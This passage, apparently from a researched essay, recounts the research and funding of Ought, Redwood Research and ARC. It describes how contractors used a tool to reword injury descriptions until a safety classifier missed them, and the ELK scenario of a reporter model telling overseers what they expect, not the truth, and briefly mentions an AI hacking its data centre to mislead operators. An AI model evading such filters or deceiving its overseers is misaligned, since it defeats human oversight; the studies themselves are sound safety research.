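More than 60 people played, spending a combined 150 hours or more a week. In October 2019 Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. It had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies players found depended on the game's particular rules or on the texts being music reviews. The trees were also still too large. One game ran for over two months without a verdict, although 22 people had worked on its 42 subquestions.

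Large trees also give mistakes more chances to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge is right about each step 90% of the time and that one wrong step spoils the result. With 42 steps, the chance of getting everything right is

0.9^42 ≈ 1%

If seven judges vote on each step and make their mistakes independently, it rises to about 89%. Ought planned to combine several people's judgements for this reason. But voting does not help if the judges all make the same mistake, which is likely when they cannot see the evidence they need.

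### Judging arguments about films

Ought's next experiment was smaller and more controlled. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) analysed 2,722 judgements of arguments about 49 film reviews by Roger Ebert. For each review, an expert who had read it wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and used quotations to argue for the claim. A second expert picked quotations to undermine the argument. At least four judges rated each step without seeing the other steps, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

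Ought compared three versions of each argument. In the first, judges saw the claim alone. In the second, they also saw quotations for and against it. The third divided the claim into smaller claims, each with its own quotations, and averaged about four steps. The first two rows of the results below include two extra reviews.

| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
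|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw some evidence did better than judges who saw none. They accepted very few false claims, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time.

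The figures are also inflated, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements separately for each row, after seeing the data. In the last row, a claim passed if every step's near-lowest rating was above 23%. When Ought instead required every step's median rating to exceed 75%, accuracy fell to 55%.

The comparison between the last two rows matters most for factored cognition. Christiano's plan needs larger trees to answer questions that smaller ones cannot. Here the extra layer made no clear difference, even though Ought's staff wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that suited the two-layer version. Two layers may be too few to show an effect. Ought hoped to reach five layers, and eventually to let untrained judges check claims about whole collections of books.

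The errors are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which suggested teenagers. The full review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults; it mentioned, for instance, that one was a college graduate. But the clues were scattered, and the second expert could not fit them into a 200-character quotation.

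Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one version of the rule. In eight, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. Adding more judges would probably not have helped much, since they would have seen the same incomplete quotations. Ought proposed simplifying the steps and letting the second expert explain what was wrong instead of only quoting, but it had not tested either change.

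### The grants and Christiano's several roles

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Ought, of $525,000, in May 2018, before any of these experiments. Dewey investigated the grant. The amount was slightly more than MIRI had received in 2016, although Ought was new and had so far produced mainly prototypes and background research.

Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* gives four reasons for the grant. Research on amplification was important and neglected. Stuhlmüller seemed ready to change his plans if they went badly. There were small signs that Ought was well run, such as its acceptance into a Stanford start-up programme. Finally, Christiano was excited about Ought's work, and Open Philanthropy wrote that "we trust his judgement".

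Christiano came up with the idea that Ought was testing. He was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, sat on Ought's board, and was donating his own money to Ought. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was its adviser and a fellow donor, but its write-up does not mention the board seat. Open Philanthropy planned to renew the grant if Ought's research impressed its own staff and technical advisers, including Christiano.

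His donations suggest that he sincerely believed in the project, and he had no obvious way to make money from a non-profit. He could still have overrated his own idea. Open Philanthropy had asked eight outside academics to review MIRI's papers, but it cited no outside review of amplification. In 2018 Ought had few results to review. By October 2019 it had recruited ten academics to advise on its experiments, but their job was to improve the methods rather than to assess whether the work would make AI safer.

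The largest donations with published amounts, up to early 2020, were:

| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 |
| 2018 | Future of Life Institute | $225,000 over two years |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 over two years |
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 |
| Announced February 2020 | Paul Christiano | $900,000 |
| Announced February 2020 | Jaan Tallinn | $150,000 |
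| Announced February 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $100,000 |

For the January 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists $1,593,333, while Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists $1,333,333. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz fund most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Ought (2020) explained in February that Ben Delo, Open Philanthropy's partner in MIRI's 2020 grant, and the donor organisation Effective Giving had made $260,000 of Open Philanthropy's money possible. That amount equals the difference between the two listings, so Good Ventures almost certainly listed only its own share.

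Open Philanthropy made three grants to Ought, totaling about $3.1 million. Open Philanthropy and Christiano together supplied 92% of the $3.8 million that Ought announced in February 2020, a total that includes the November 2019 grant. Ought therefore depended almost entirely on Christiano and a funder he advised.

The renewals do not show that the experiments had gone well. Open Philanthropy made the November 2019 grant a month after Ought said that its method was not yet reliable, and the short grant description does not assess the results. The committee that set the size of MIRI's grants also set the size of the January 2020 grant to Ought, and it saw the pros and cons much as before.

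### The turn to Elicit

Ought had always intended to replace its human workers with machines. Its first attempts, in 2019, used OpenAI's GPT-2. After training, the model could split questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" into smaller ones, and a program then looked up the answers on Google. The system answered about 30% of such questions correctly. On estimation questions like the one about the frog, the model chose the same next step as a person only 15% of the time.

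Ought then worked on forecasting, and after that on a research assistant called Elicit. According to Ought's *Updates*, Elicit's users use it to find academic papers, ask questions about them and summarise their findings. Ought also released software and a tutorial for people who wanted to divide tasks among language models.

One of Ought's co-founders defended Elicit as a continuation of the earlier research. Engineers can train a model on a whole task and reward it for good results, or they can break the task into smaller steps that people understand. The co-founder thought the stepwise method might be safer if it could perform as well, and called Elicit Ought's bet on it. Questions about the scientific literature suited the test because answering them can be divided into finding papers, extracting the relevant facts and combining them. Working on a product had also exposed gaps between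 the research's assumptions and what happened in practice.

The co-founder's other argument, which did not depend on decomposition, was that AI was improving fastest at tasks with quick, measurable results, such as getting people to click on things. A tool that helped people reason about policy or AI safety might restore some balance.

One objection is that Elicit is mainly a product. Its customers want accurate literature reviews and have no particular reason to care whether the method would work for supervising a system more capable than they are. Elicit could succeed commercially because of good design or a low price. Researchers would not learn much from its failure either, unless they knew that dividing the work caused it.

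A product like Elicit can still somewhat weaken the fear that safer methods must be less competitive, if it works in steps and keeps pace for years with systems that don't break tasks into steps. But because Elicit's users mostly face mistakes rather than deception, its success would not show that a weak judge can catch a stronger system trying to mislead it, which Ought had tried to test in its games with malicious experts.

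Ought's funders had reason to expect its move towards a product. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2018 that it expected Ought to become more application-driven if the research went well. At the end of that year, Ought admitted that it had not made clear to what extent it was a research lab and to what extent it was aiming at a product. By July 2022, it had also received $5 million from the Future Fund, which was financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This was more than Open Philanthropy's three grants combined.

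### Elicit as a company

In September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Most of the staff moved to the new company. Ought's board members, Christiano, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans, had no stake in it and made the decision with an independent valuation. Ought kept shares in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit became profitable. Donors' money had thus helped create a company whose success could pay for more research.

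When Elicit became independent, it raised $9 million and had more than 200,000 monthly users. By February 2025, when it raised a further $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, its monthly users had doubled to 400,000. By October 2026 it was advertising that over 5 million researchers trusted it, but that figure is probably cumulative and so not comparable with the monthly ones.

Elicit also does more of the work by itself. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) describes a shared workspace for researchers and AI agents. A month later, Annamalai (2026) announced in *Introducing Routines* that Elicit's agent could search for new evidence every day or week, update a user's summary and report what had changed. A user who relies on such an agent has to judge work they did not watch, which is a mild version of the problem Ought set out to solve.

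Elicit's recent tests concern search quality. In *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*, Prasad (2026) found that on a set of biomedical questions, Elicit's first 50 results included 60.3% of the papers they should have, against 40.3% for the best of four web search engines. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, a higher proportion of Elicit's results are relevant than in the searches behind completed literature reviews, but Elicit misses more relevant papers. The wiki also concludes that people should still check the data Elicit extracts. Elicit makes this easier by linking each sentence it writes to a source, so a reader can check one claim at a time. However, the reader can still miss evidence that is absent from the quoted passage, as the judges of the film reviews did.

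## Redwood Research: training a language model to avoid one kind of failure

Ought wanted to know whether people could judge a system's answers correctly. But if a system gives millions of answers, even people who judge well can check only a small share of them, and one very bad answer might cause a disaster. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, took up this problem in its first project, which began in August 2021. Its researchers tried to make a language model continue stories without ever describing an injury.

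Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito led Redwood, which had ten staff by October 2021. Shlegeris had worked at MIRI for two years, but Redwood concentrated on prosaic alignment. It aimed to do valuable research that would not otherwise happen, mainly by working out how to use ideas such as amplification in practice. Christiano, who had just founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed the injury project. He also sat on Redwood's board with Thomas and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

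### Why injuries in stories

*Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) describes the problem the task was meant to model. Suppose engineers have a very powerful AI that must never do a certain thing, such as deceive its creators, and a slow but reliable way to tell whether an output does it. They might ask a person to study the output, or use an amplified process like those Ought was testing. This check is too slow to run on every output, so they need a fast program that imitates it and rejects outputs when in doubt. In Redwood's version, the AI was a story-writing model, the forbidden behaviour was describing an injury, and the slow check was a contractor reading the text.

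Training from human feedback mostly improves a model's typical behaviour. If a model fails once in 100,000 outputs, its average score barely drops, but over 100 million outputs it fails about 1,000 times. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) called the goal of avoiding even one such failure "high-stakes reliability". They chose injuries as the failure to avoid because people without special training can recognise them and because fairly small models could do the task acceptably. They still had to clarify what counted as an injury. Damage to skeletons and robots did not, for example, and the contractors had to ask about vampires and the Terminator.

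Shlegeris thought the techniques might be early steps towards those that powerful systems would need, and a baseline for judging more elaborate ideas. He also wanted people to be able to enforce worst-case guarantees on the best AI systems at every stage of development, starting with the systems that existed then.

### From classifier to filter

The method had five steps:

1. The researchers trained GPT-Neo, a freely available language model, on fan fiction. Given three sentences of a story, it wrote a fourth.
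2. Contractors read examples and labelled each one as injurious, not injurious or unsure. The researchers treated "unsure" as injurious.
3. The researchers trained a smaller model, the classifier, on 166,210 labelled examples. It gave each new example a score, with higher scores meaning that an injury was more likely.
4. A filter discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold, and the story-writing model tried again until one passed.
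5. People searched for injuries that the classifier missed. The researchers added these to the training data and trained a new classifier.

The last step is called adversarial training. The researchers had also planned to train the story-writing model itself to avoid injuries, so it would not need a filter. They dropped this plan after concluding that engineers could probably build the classifier into the model and filter its output with about 0.1% more computation.

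Redwood at first used whichever stories came first in an alphabetical list of files, and these were almost entirely about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. If a character asked the narrator's name, the model answered "Alex" about 70% of the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* reports that the project involved a dozen researchers, thousands of dollars of computing and 4,300 Alex Rider stories.

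Early classifiers had trouble with indirect descriptions. In one example from September 2021, the classifier let through a passage in which the narrator shoots at a man and the next sentence is "It had the effect that you'd expect."

The researchers made the filter as strict as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. They chose a threshold of about 0.2%, at which the filter rejected more than half of the sentences the model proposed. Readers who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences still preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference in quality.

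Being this strict had little downside because most fiction is not about fighting. Shlegeris estimated that fewer than 1% of random fan fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, so the model could usually find a harmless sentence. Ziegler and colleagues warned that other tasks might not allow such a strict threshold. A filter for a medical assistant, for instance, could hardly reject every sentence that might involve an injury.

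### Searching for failures

Redwood estimated that finding one failure by labelling random examples would take about 30,000 examples and cost $10,000, so the researchers searched for failures deliberately, in three rounds.

| Round | How they produced examples | Added to training data | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors wrote them by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | GPT-3 paraphrased successful examples | 12,514 | 21% |
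| 3 | Contractors rewrote text with a special tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first and third rounds, contractors could submit an example if it scored below 5% and they believed it described an injury. Whether an example described an injury was often debatable, and fewer than half of the first-round submissions ended up labeled "injurious."

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. A contractor could keep the injury in the story while changing the surrounding words until the classifier missed it.

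Shlegeris found that automatic searches helped less than he expected. If a second model can spot injuries that the classifier misses, engineers can run both models in the finished filter. People can still improve the classifier during training, because they cannot check every sentence once the filter is in use.

### What the 2022 paper found

Ziegler and colleagues compared the original classifier with the one they had after all three rounds. They trained both on the same number of examples, so any difference would come from the kind of examples rather than the quantity.

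| Measure | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fool it with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to fool it without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless examples rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, but a contractor with the tool could still do it in less than half an hour. One early reader had hoped for a method that made failures many orders of magnitude harder to find.

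On ordinary text, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Because its threshold was strict, the original classifier already missed fewer than one injury in a thousand. The researchers labelled 100,033 examples for the test, but failures were so rare that they would have needed something like a million to show that the failure rate had halved.

Even this failure rate would be too high for a system whose every failure was a catastrophe. The final classifier accepted roughly 74,000 test examples, two of which described injuries. At that rate, a system that produced 100 million sentences would describe about 2,700 injuries, although an estimate based on two misses could easily be several times too high or too low.

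The failures that contractors found seemed to become milder. One researcher rated ten examples for each classifier without knowing which one each example had fooled. The worst example for the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final one only implied that a character's father had died.

But the researchers were stronger attackers than the contractors, and found more direct injuries when they used the tool themselves. After publication, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes writing a sentence that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and continued with odd phrases about patrol vehicles and watercraft, chosen with the tool's help to lower the score. The classifier scored the sentence at 0.10%, low enough to pass even the strict filter.

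### The team's own verdict

In September 2022 Ziegler, the paper's lead author, reviewed the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022). The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury. Ziegler wrote that it "fell well short of that target" and regretted that Redwood's original announcement had made the results sound better than they were.

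He thought some of the team's choices had made success less likely. It had told contractors to get the score as low as possible while still describing an injury, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier got little training on the worst failures. The team had also updated the classifier only once during the final round, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. And the classifier was too small to learn much from the examples. Even with a lenient threshold of 50%, it passed more than 99% of a held-out set of rewrites, most of which described injuries.

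Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. It could then reject text that looked like an attack without getting better at spotting injuries elsewhere. He expected the same problem with far more powerful systems. If an attack is too weak to fool a model, the model may learn to resist that attack without becoming safer in general.

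The analogy was also flawed, because the classifier often failed when it did not understand the story, while the disasters that worried Redwood would take great skill. For example, an AI might hack into the data centre that runs it and feed its operators false information. An AI with the skill to do this should also be able to refrain from it. A larger classifier would have made fewer mistakes about stories, but this would have taught researchers little about how to make a capable AI choose not to cause harm.

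Shlegeris had noticed this difficulty in 2021. He had planned to excuse the classifier for missing an injury if the story-writing model did not understand the injury either, though he found this exception hard to define. The paper's main test instead counted every injury that the labellers identified. Ziegler later proposed counting only vividly described injuries and training the story-writing model itself, so that the model would have to know how to describe an injury to fail.

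The injury project was not the kind of informative failure Christiano had hoped for in 2016. Ziegler thought the team's own mistakes might explain the result, so he did not conclude that adversarial training could not work. The project did give the team a better idea of how to run the next experiment. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check, but stopped after several months because it had made less progress than it wanted.

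Shlegeris was harsher in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt), a later conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. He said the project had gone "surprisingly badly" and had little influence. Redwood had paid people to trick a model and then retrained it on their successes, much as developers now do to stop users getting around a model's safeguards. But when Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez whether the paper had helped with constitutional classifiers, Anthropic's filters against dangerous uses of its models, Perez said it had not helped much. Shlegeris wished Redwood had assumed its first attempt would be poor and started with a one-month project. He attributed the overly positive announcement partly to pressure to look strong while Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff.

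### The grants

Open Philanthropy provided about 95% of the $26.7 million in grants listed below. The rest was a 2022 grant from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the largest in its round.

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Listed under November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $9.42 million in four grants |
| First half of 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.27 million |
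| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $10.7 million over 18 months |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $5.3 million |

Good Ventures lists only two grants to Redwood for the first period, totalling $8.79 million. It may have left out money from other donors, as it apparently did with Ought, but neither organisation explains the $630,000 difference.

Open Philanthropy published almost no reasoning for the 2021 grants. Its write-up describes Redwood in a single sentence and does not assess the research or explain the amount. It lists Nick Beckstead as the investigator, though he did not write it. Beckstead had also run the 2016 investigation of MIRI, which led to a grant about one-nineteenth as large but with a much fuller public explanation.

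MIRI had years of research to review in 2016, whereas Redwood's first project was only a few months old in November 2021. Open Philanthropy may have known a good deal that it did not publish, since Karnofsky, its co-chief executive, sat on Redwood's board. But the write-up did not mention his board seat or explain to other donors why Redwood deserved $9.42 million. Christiano was close to both the funder and the grantee, as he had been with Ought.

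The August 2022 grant came to about $7.1 million a year, nearly twice the annual rate of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy made it three months after the paper appeared and a month before Ziegler publicly acknowledged how far the project had fallen short. Karnofsky may already have known about the weaknesses, since Shlegeris recalls him as the most helpful of the people who complained about the original announcement.

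### Was the research worth the money?

In March 2023 a group of critics argued that Redwood had produced too little for the roughly $21 million it had received. They were impressed by one of Redwood's papers on the inner workings of language models, but thought pairs of independent researchers or doctoral students had done equally good work. They had also seen some of Redwood's unpublished research and thought it was generally weaker. They later estimated that Redwood could have achieved at least as much with $4–8 million over two years.

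The critics thought the injury project's failure was predictable. Researchers had tried for almost a decade to make image classifiers resist tiny changes to a picture, with limited success. Redwood had taken on a harder version, in which attackers could write anything they liked. The critics did not object to the choice of problem, but thought more senior machine learning researchers might have brought a new idea to it or abandoned the approach sooner.

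The critics compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. By their calculation, Redwood had 3.5 times as much funding but did not produce 3.5 times as much. This ratio overstates what Redwood spent on research, because it spent about a third of its money on Constellation, an office it ran for several organisations. Without that third, the ratio is a little over two. Redwood also paid engineers $150,000–250,000 a year, while academic researchers in the area earned about $40,000–50,000. The critics acknowledged that Redwood compared better by number of researchers.

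Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI in 2016 and later advised Redwood, replied that any ambitious project that fails looks doomed in hindsight. People had told him that many of his own most successful projects would not work. He blamed Redwood's execution, saying it should have begun with the simplest case instead of trying to handle unrestricted attacks and a definition of failure that depended on human judgement at the same time. He also thought Redwood could have recognised within a month or two that its later experiments were not working.

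Thomas agreed that Redwood had produced too little, and said its worst mistake had been growing too quickly. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both of Open Philanthropy, had warned him about this several times. Thomas denied that the team had been unaware of the earlier research, saying it had read the literature and consulted experts before starting.

Another commenter doubted that a smaller grant to Redwood would have meant more money for other laboratories, because Open Philanthropy had more money than it knew how to spend. Steinhardt answered that Redwood had also used up grantmakers' time, and that some academics he considered obvious candidates for funding had received nothing. If staff time limited Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, a large grant to one organisation could be sensible even if several small ones would have produced more research per dollar.

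Redwood later shifted its research to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and then to AI control, which aims to prevent serious harm even if a model is misaligned.

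## The Alignment Research Center: theory aimed at machine learning systems

Redwood could train its filter because its contractors could usually recognise a description of an injury. People may find it much harder to judge what a very capable AI has done, even with a lot of help. In 2021 Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, to look for training methods that would work despite this difficulty.

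Christiano had left OpenAI at the end of January that year. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session held that spring, he said he mainly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that OpenAI was not the best place for it. He would probably have gone sooner if a colleague's departure had not left him managing the alignment team. He still valued experiments. He thought people might fail at alignment simply by doing a poor job under pressure, and that teams practising on the newest models were the best protection.

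ARC's first aim was to find an algorithm that AI companies could adopt immediately and that would better prepare them for later alignment problems. Christiano gave roughly even odds that someone could develop an algorithm that should, on paper, align powerful machine learning systems. He said most people around him thought this unlikely but were glad he was trying.

### Proposing and breaking

ARC's researchers propose a training method, then look for a plausible, even if unlikely, situation in which a model trained that way would behave badly. If they find one, they change or drop the method and start again. They want a method that keeps working however large models become and whatever they learn, without making the models much weaker than their competitors.

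Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring* (December 2021) explains that the researchers can nearly always rule out an algorithm without running an experiment, so they do most of their work with pen and paper and get through many ideas quickly. ARC acknowledges on its home page that this approach may miss methods that work only because real models have some helpful structure. Such a method can be good enough for every system that anyone builds, even if it fails ARC's test.

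### The diamond in the vault

ARC published its first major report in December 2021. Christiano wrote it with Mark Xu, ARC's other researcher, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. It is about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to answer honestly when it has information that its overseers lack. It covers only straightforward questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model has it.

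The main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner watches the diamond through a camera. A model called the predictor has learned to forecast what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, such as locking a door or moving a robot arm. The AI searches for actions whose forecast video shows the diamond in its place.

Some of those actions may leave the diamond unprotected. A thief could take it and put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor may have to infer that the screen is there. But it outputs only the video, which looks fine to the owner.

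Engineers could add a second model, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. This training could produce a *direct translator*, which reports in human terms what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond. The danger is that it could instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

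| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer a person would mark as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts up a screen | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first two cases the reporters give the same answers, so they earn the same score. As *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out, training then gives the AI no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner believes. The third case is worse. If it gets into the training data, the person marks the wrong answer as correct, and training favours the human simulator. Engineers cannot remove such cases, because they do not know which ones they are.

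Christiano had answered Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example by relying on a smarter overseer. In the ELK report, he and his co-authors also strengthened the overseer, giving a person AI assistants that could run experiments and check arguments, but only limited computing power to train them. They assumed that the predictor would still know things that the person and the assistants could not find out within that computing budget. In the 2021 question session, Christiano said he had begun this project after getting a clear picture of amplification's limits.

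### One fix and its counterexample

One proposal is to favour the reporter that does less computing. The human simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning about the video, while the direct translator can use what the predictor has already worked out. Engineers could train the reporter to minimise

errors + λ × computing steps

where λ is a small positive number. If two reporters make equally few errors, the cheaper one wins. Suppose, for illustration, that the translator needs 10 million steps to answer a question and the simulator needs a billion. The penalty selects the translator.

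This proposal can fail if the predictor has no separate representation of a diamond. The predictor might instead track the vault atom by atom, so that finding out whether the diamond is there means going through a large part of its calculations. The translator might then need a trillion steps. Working out what a person would conclude from the video is no harder than before, so the simulator would still need only a billion steps, and the same penalty would now select it.

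A defender of the proposal could ask questions that force the simulator to do more work. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that the person questioning the reporter cannot think of any such questions, but allows that whoever designs the training method might find a trick. Favouring the simpler reporter fails similarly, since translating between the predictor's view of the world and a person's may be extremely complicated. Checking the vault afterwards may not help either, because the tampering could connect the camera and controls to a simulation so convincing that nothing the owner does reveals the theft.

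ARC suspected that better training data alone would not solve the problem, and that engineers would have to reward or penalise something about the model's internal structure.

### The prize contest

In early 2022 ARC invited the public to submit proposals by 15 February. A proposal could win $5,000 by handling all the published counterexamples, even if ARC then found a new one that broke it. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

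The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. The number of winners is weak evidence of how close anyone came to a solution, because ARC also rewarded ideas it already knew and people who showed that they understood the problem.

In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky said that the contest existed mostly to help the Alignment Research Center (ARC) find researchers to hire. It did attract newcomers, including one winner who had been on the discussion site LessWrong for about a month. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, this winner said that the award made them want to try harder, and then disputed one of ARC's counterexamples. Karnofsky's own proposals would have earned $15,000, but ARC ruled him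 ineligible because he sat on its board.

Thomas and Eli (2022), in an overview of alignment research, considered ELK one of the most promising approaches but were unsure whether a solution existed even in theory. They also warned that, even with a solution, engineers who train an AI to avoid thoughts that the reporter flags may push it towards harmful thoughts that the reporter misses. Redwood's contractors had done something similar when they reworded descriptions of injuries until the classifier accepted them.

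### From honest answers to explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to a more basic problem. In June 2026 it described its research as an attempt to produce formal explanations of why neural networks behave as they do, though it still referred readers to the 2021 report for its broader agenda. Longterm Wiki reproduces an ARC summary that compares the work to a combination of interpretability and formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification.

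One current goal is to beat random sampling as a way of understanding a network's outputs. The usual way to learn how often a network fails is to run it on many random inputs and count. If it fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N runs is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a failure happens once in a million runs, 100,000 runs give only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Redwood had this problem when it tried to measure whether its filter had improved. A method that used the network's internal structure might give a better estimate with the same amount of computing.

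Explanations might also help the owner of the vault. Normally the predictor forecasts a video of a diamond because it predicts that the diamond will be there. If researchers could state that reason precisely, they could check whether it also accounted for the forecast in a new case. If a plan involved putting a screen in front of the camera, the predictor would forecast the same video for a different reason, and the owner could reject the plan without understanding the trick. No one yet knows how to produce such explanations for the largest models.

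ARC also did some experimental work. Beth Barnes led a project there to test how close language models were to being able to seize power. The project later became METR, a separate organisation. Christiano was ARC's executive director in July 2026, and also advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Research targets and research methods

ARC aims to align the prosaic kind of AI that Christiano described in 2016, but its method is almost entirely theoretical. It therefore does not fit a division of the field into theorists who follow MIRI and experimenters who follow Christiano.

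| Work | Target | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations | Any sufficiently capable reasoner | Theory |
| MIRI's machine learning agenda | Advanced machine learning systems | Mostly theory |
| ARC's work on ELK | Advanced machine learning systems | Theory |
| Redwood's injury project | Advanced machine learning systems | Experiments on models |
| Ought's early work | Machine learning systems trained by amplification | Experiments on people |

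The Alignment Research Center (ARC) called its own style of theory "algorithm-first" and MIRI's "understanding-first". ARC starts with a training method rather than a theory of reasoning, and asks how the method could go wrong. In 2021 Christiano said that MIRI's work on logical induction sometimes helped his own thinking, but that he would much prefer research that addressed the problem more directly. Some people could contribute to both approaches. Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote the paper on HOL that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had admired, received $3,000 from ARC for an early ELK proposal.

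Open Philanthropy's advisers thought agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That objection does not apply to ARC, which works on deep learning systems. But ARC shares other weaknesses with MIRI. Its researchers get little feedback from experiments, and outsiders have trouble telling whether they are making progress. ARC also thought that most MIRI researchers considered ARC's goal unachievable without a philosophical breakthrough.

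ARC argued that the search was worthwhile as long as success was reasonably likely, because few people had tried and even a failure should show why the problem was hard. Wei Dai's objection to Christiano's 2016 essay also applies here, since breaking 197 proposals does not show that the next one will fail. But ARC's counterexamples provide more evidence than a count of broken proposals would, because one counterexample can rule out a whole family of methods.

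Theoretical work can also be slow, which matters for a bet on early AI. Christiano hoped for useful results within a few years. In December 2021 he told Filan there was a 5–10% chance that within 10 years AI could do most of what people do, much faster. He put the chance of AI changing the world on that scale at about 25% within 20 years and 50% within 40. On those odds, a slow theoretical project would probably have time to finish.

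### Who paid for ARC

Ought and Redwood had both received large grants by the end of 2021, but ARC was not looking for donations that December. Open Philanthropy lists only two grants to ARC, both for general support. It gave $265,000 in March 2022 and $1.25 million over two years in November 2022. Together, these grants come to about a seventeenth of what Open Philanthropy gave Redwood.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists grants by Jaan Tallinn and two other funders in the second half of that year. The list includes $542,000 for Ought but nothing for ARC. A reader of ARC's hiring post asked whether Open Philanthropy funded ARC, and it remains unclear who funded it in 2021. Christiano could have covered some of the costs himself, since he had earlier given Ought $900,000, but there is no public evidence that he did.

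The cost was probably modest. Christiano was at first the only employee, and ARC had two researchers at the end of the year. It advertised full-time salaries of $150,000 to $400,000, so two researchers would cost $300,000 to $800,000 a year. Even the lower figure exceeds Open Philanthropy's first grant, and so do the prizes alone, so ARC almost certainly had another source of money in early 2022. At some point it received money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which Christiano says ARC returned to the bankruptcy estate in November 2023.

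Open Philanthropy had close ties to ARC before giving it any money, since Karnofsky sat on ARC's board and Cotra co-wrote the ELK report. Cotra's time was a contribution, but it does not appear in any list of grants. A count of Open Philanthropy's listed grants for prosaic alignment up to the end of 2021 should therefore include nothing for ARC.

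## How large a share the bet received

By the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $12.5 million to Ought, Redwood and ARC, and $14.6 million to MIRI, so the first three groups had received 46% of the combined total. But in 2021 alone, they received only about 13% of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, because most of that year's money went to policy research. Other reasonable definitions of the bet and the total give shares from 9% to 83%.

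### The three groups and MIRI

The narrow count covers only Ought, Redwood and ARC.

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy grants through 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $525,000 + $1,000,000 + $1,593,333 | $3,118,333 |
| Redwood | $9,420,000 | $9,420,000 |
| ARC | None | $0 |
| **The three groups** | | **$12,538,333** |
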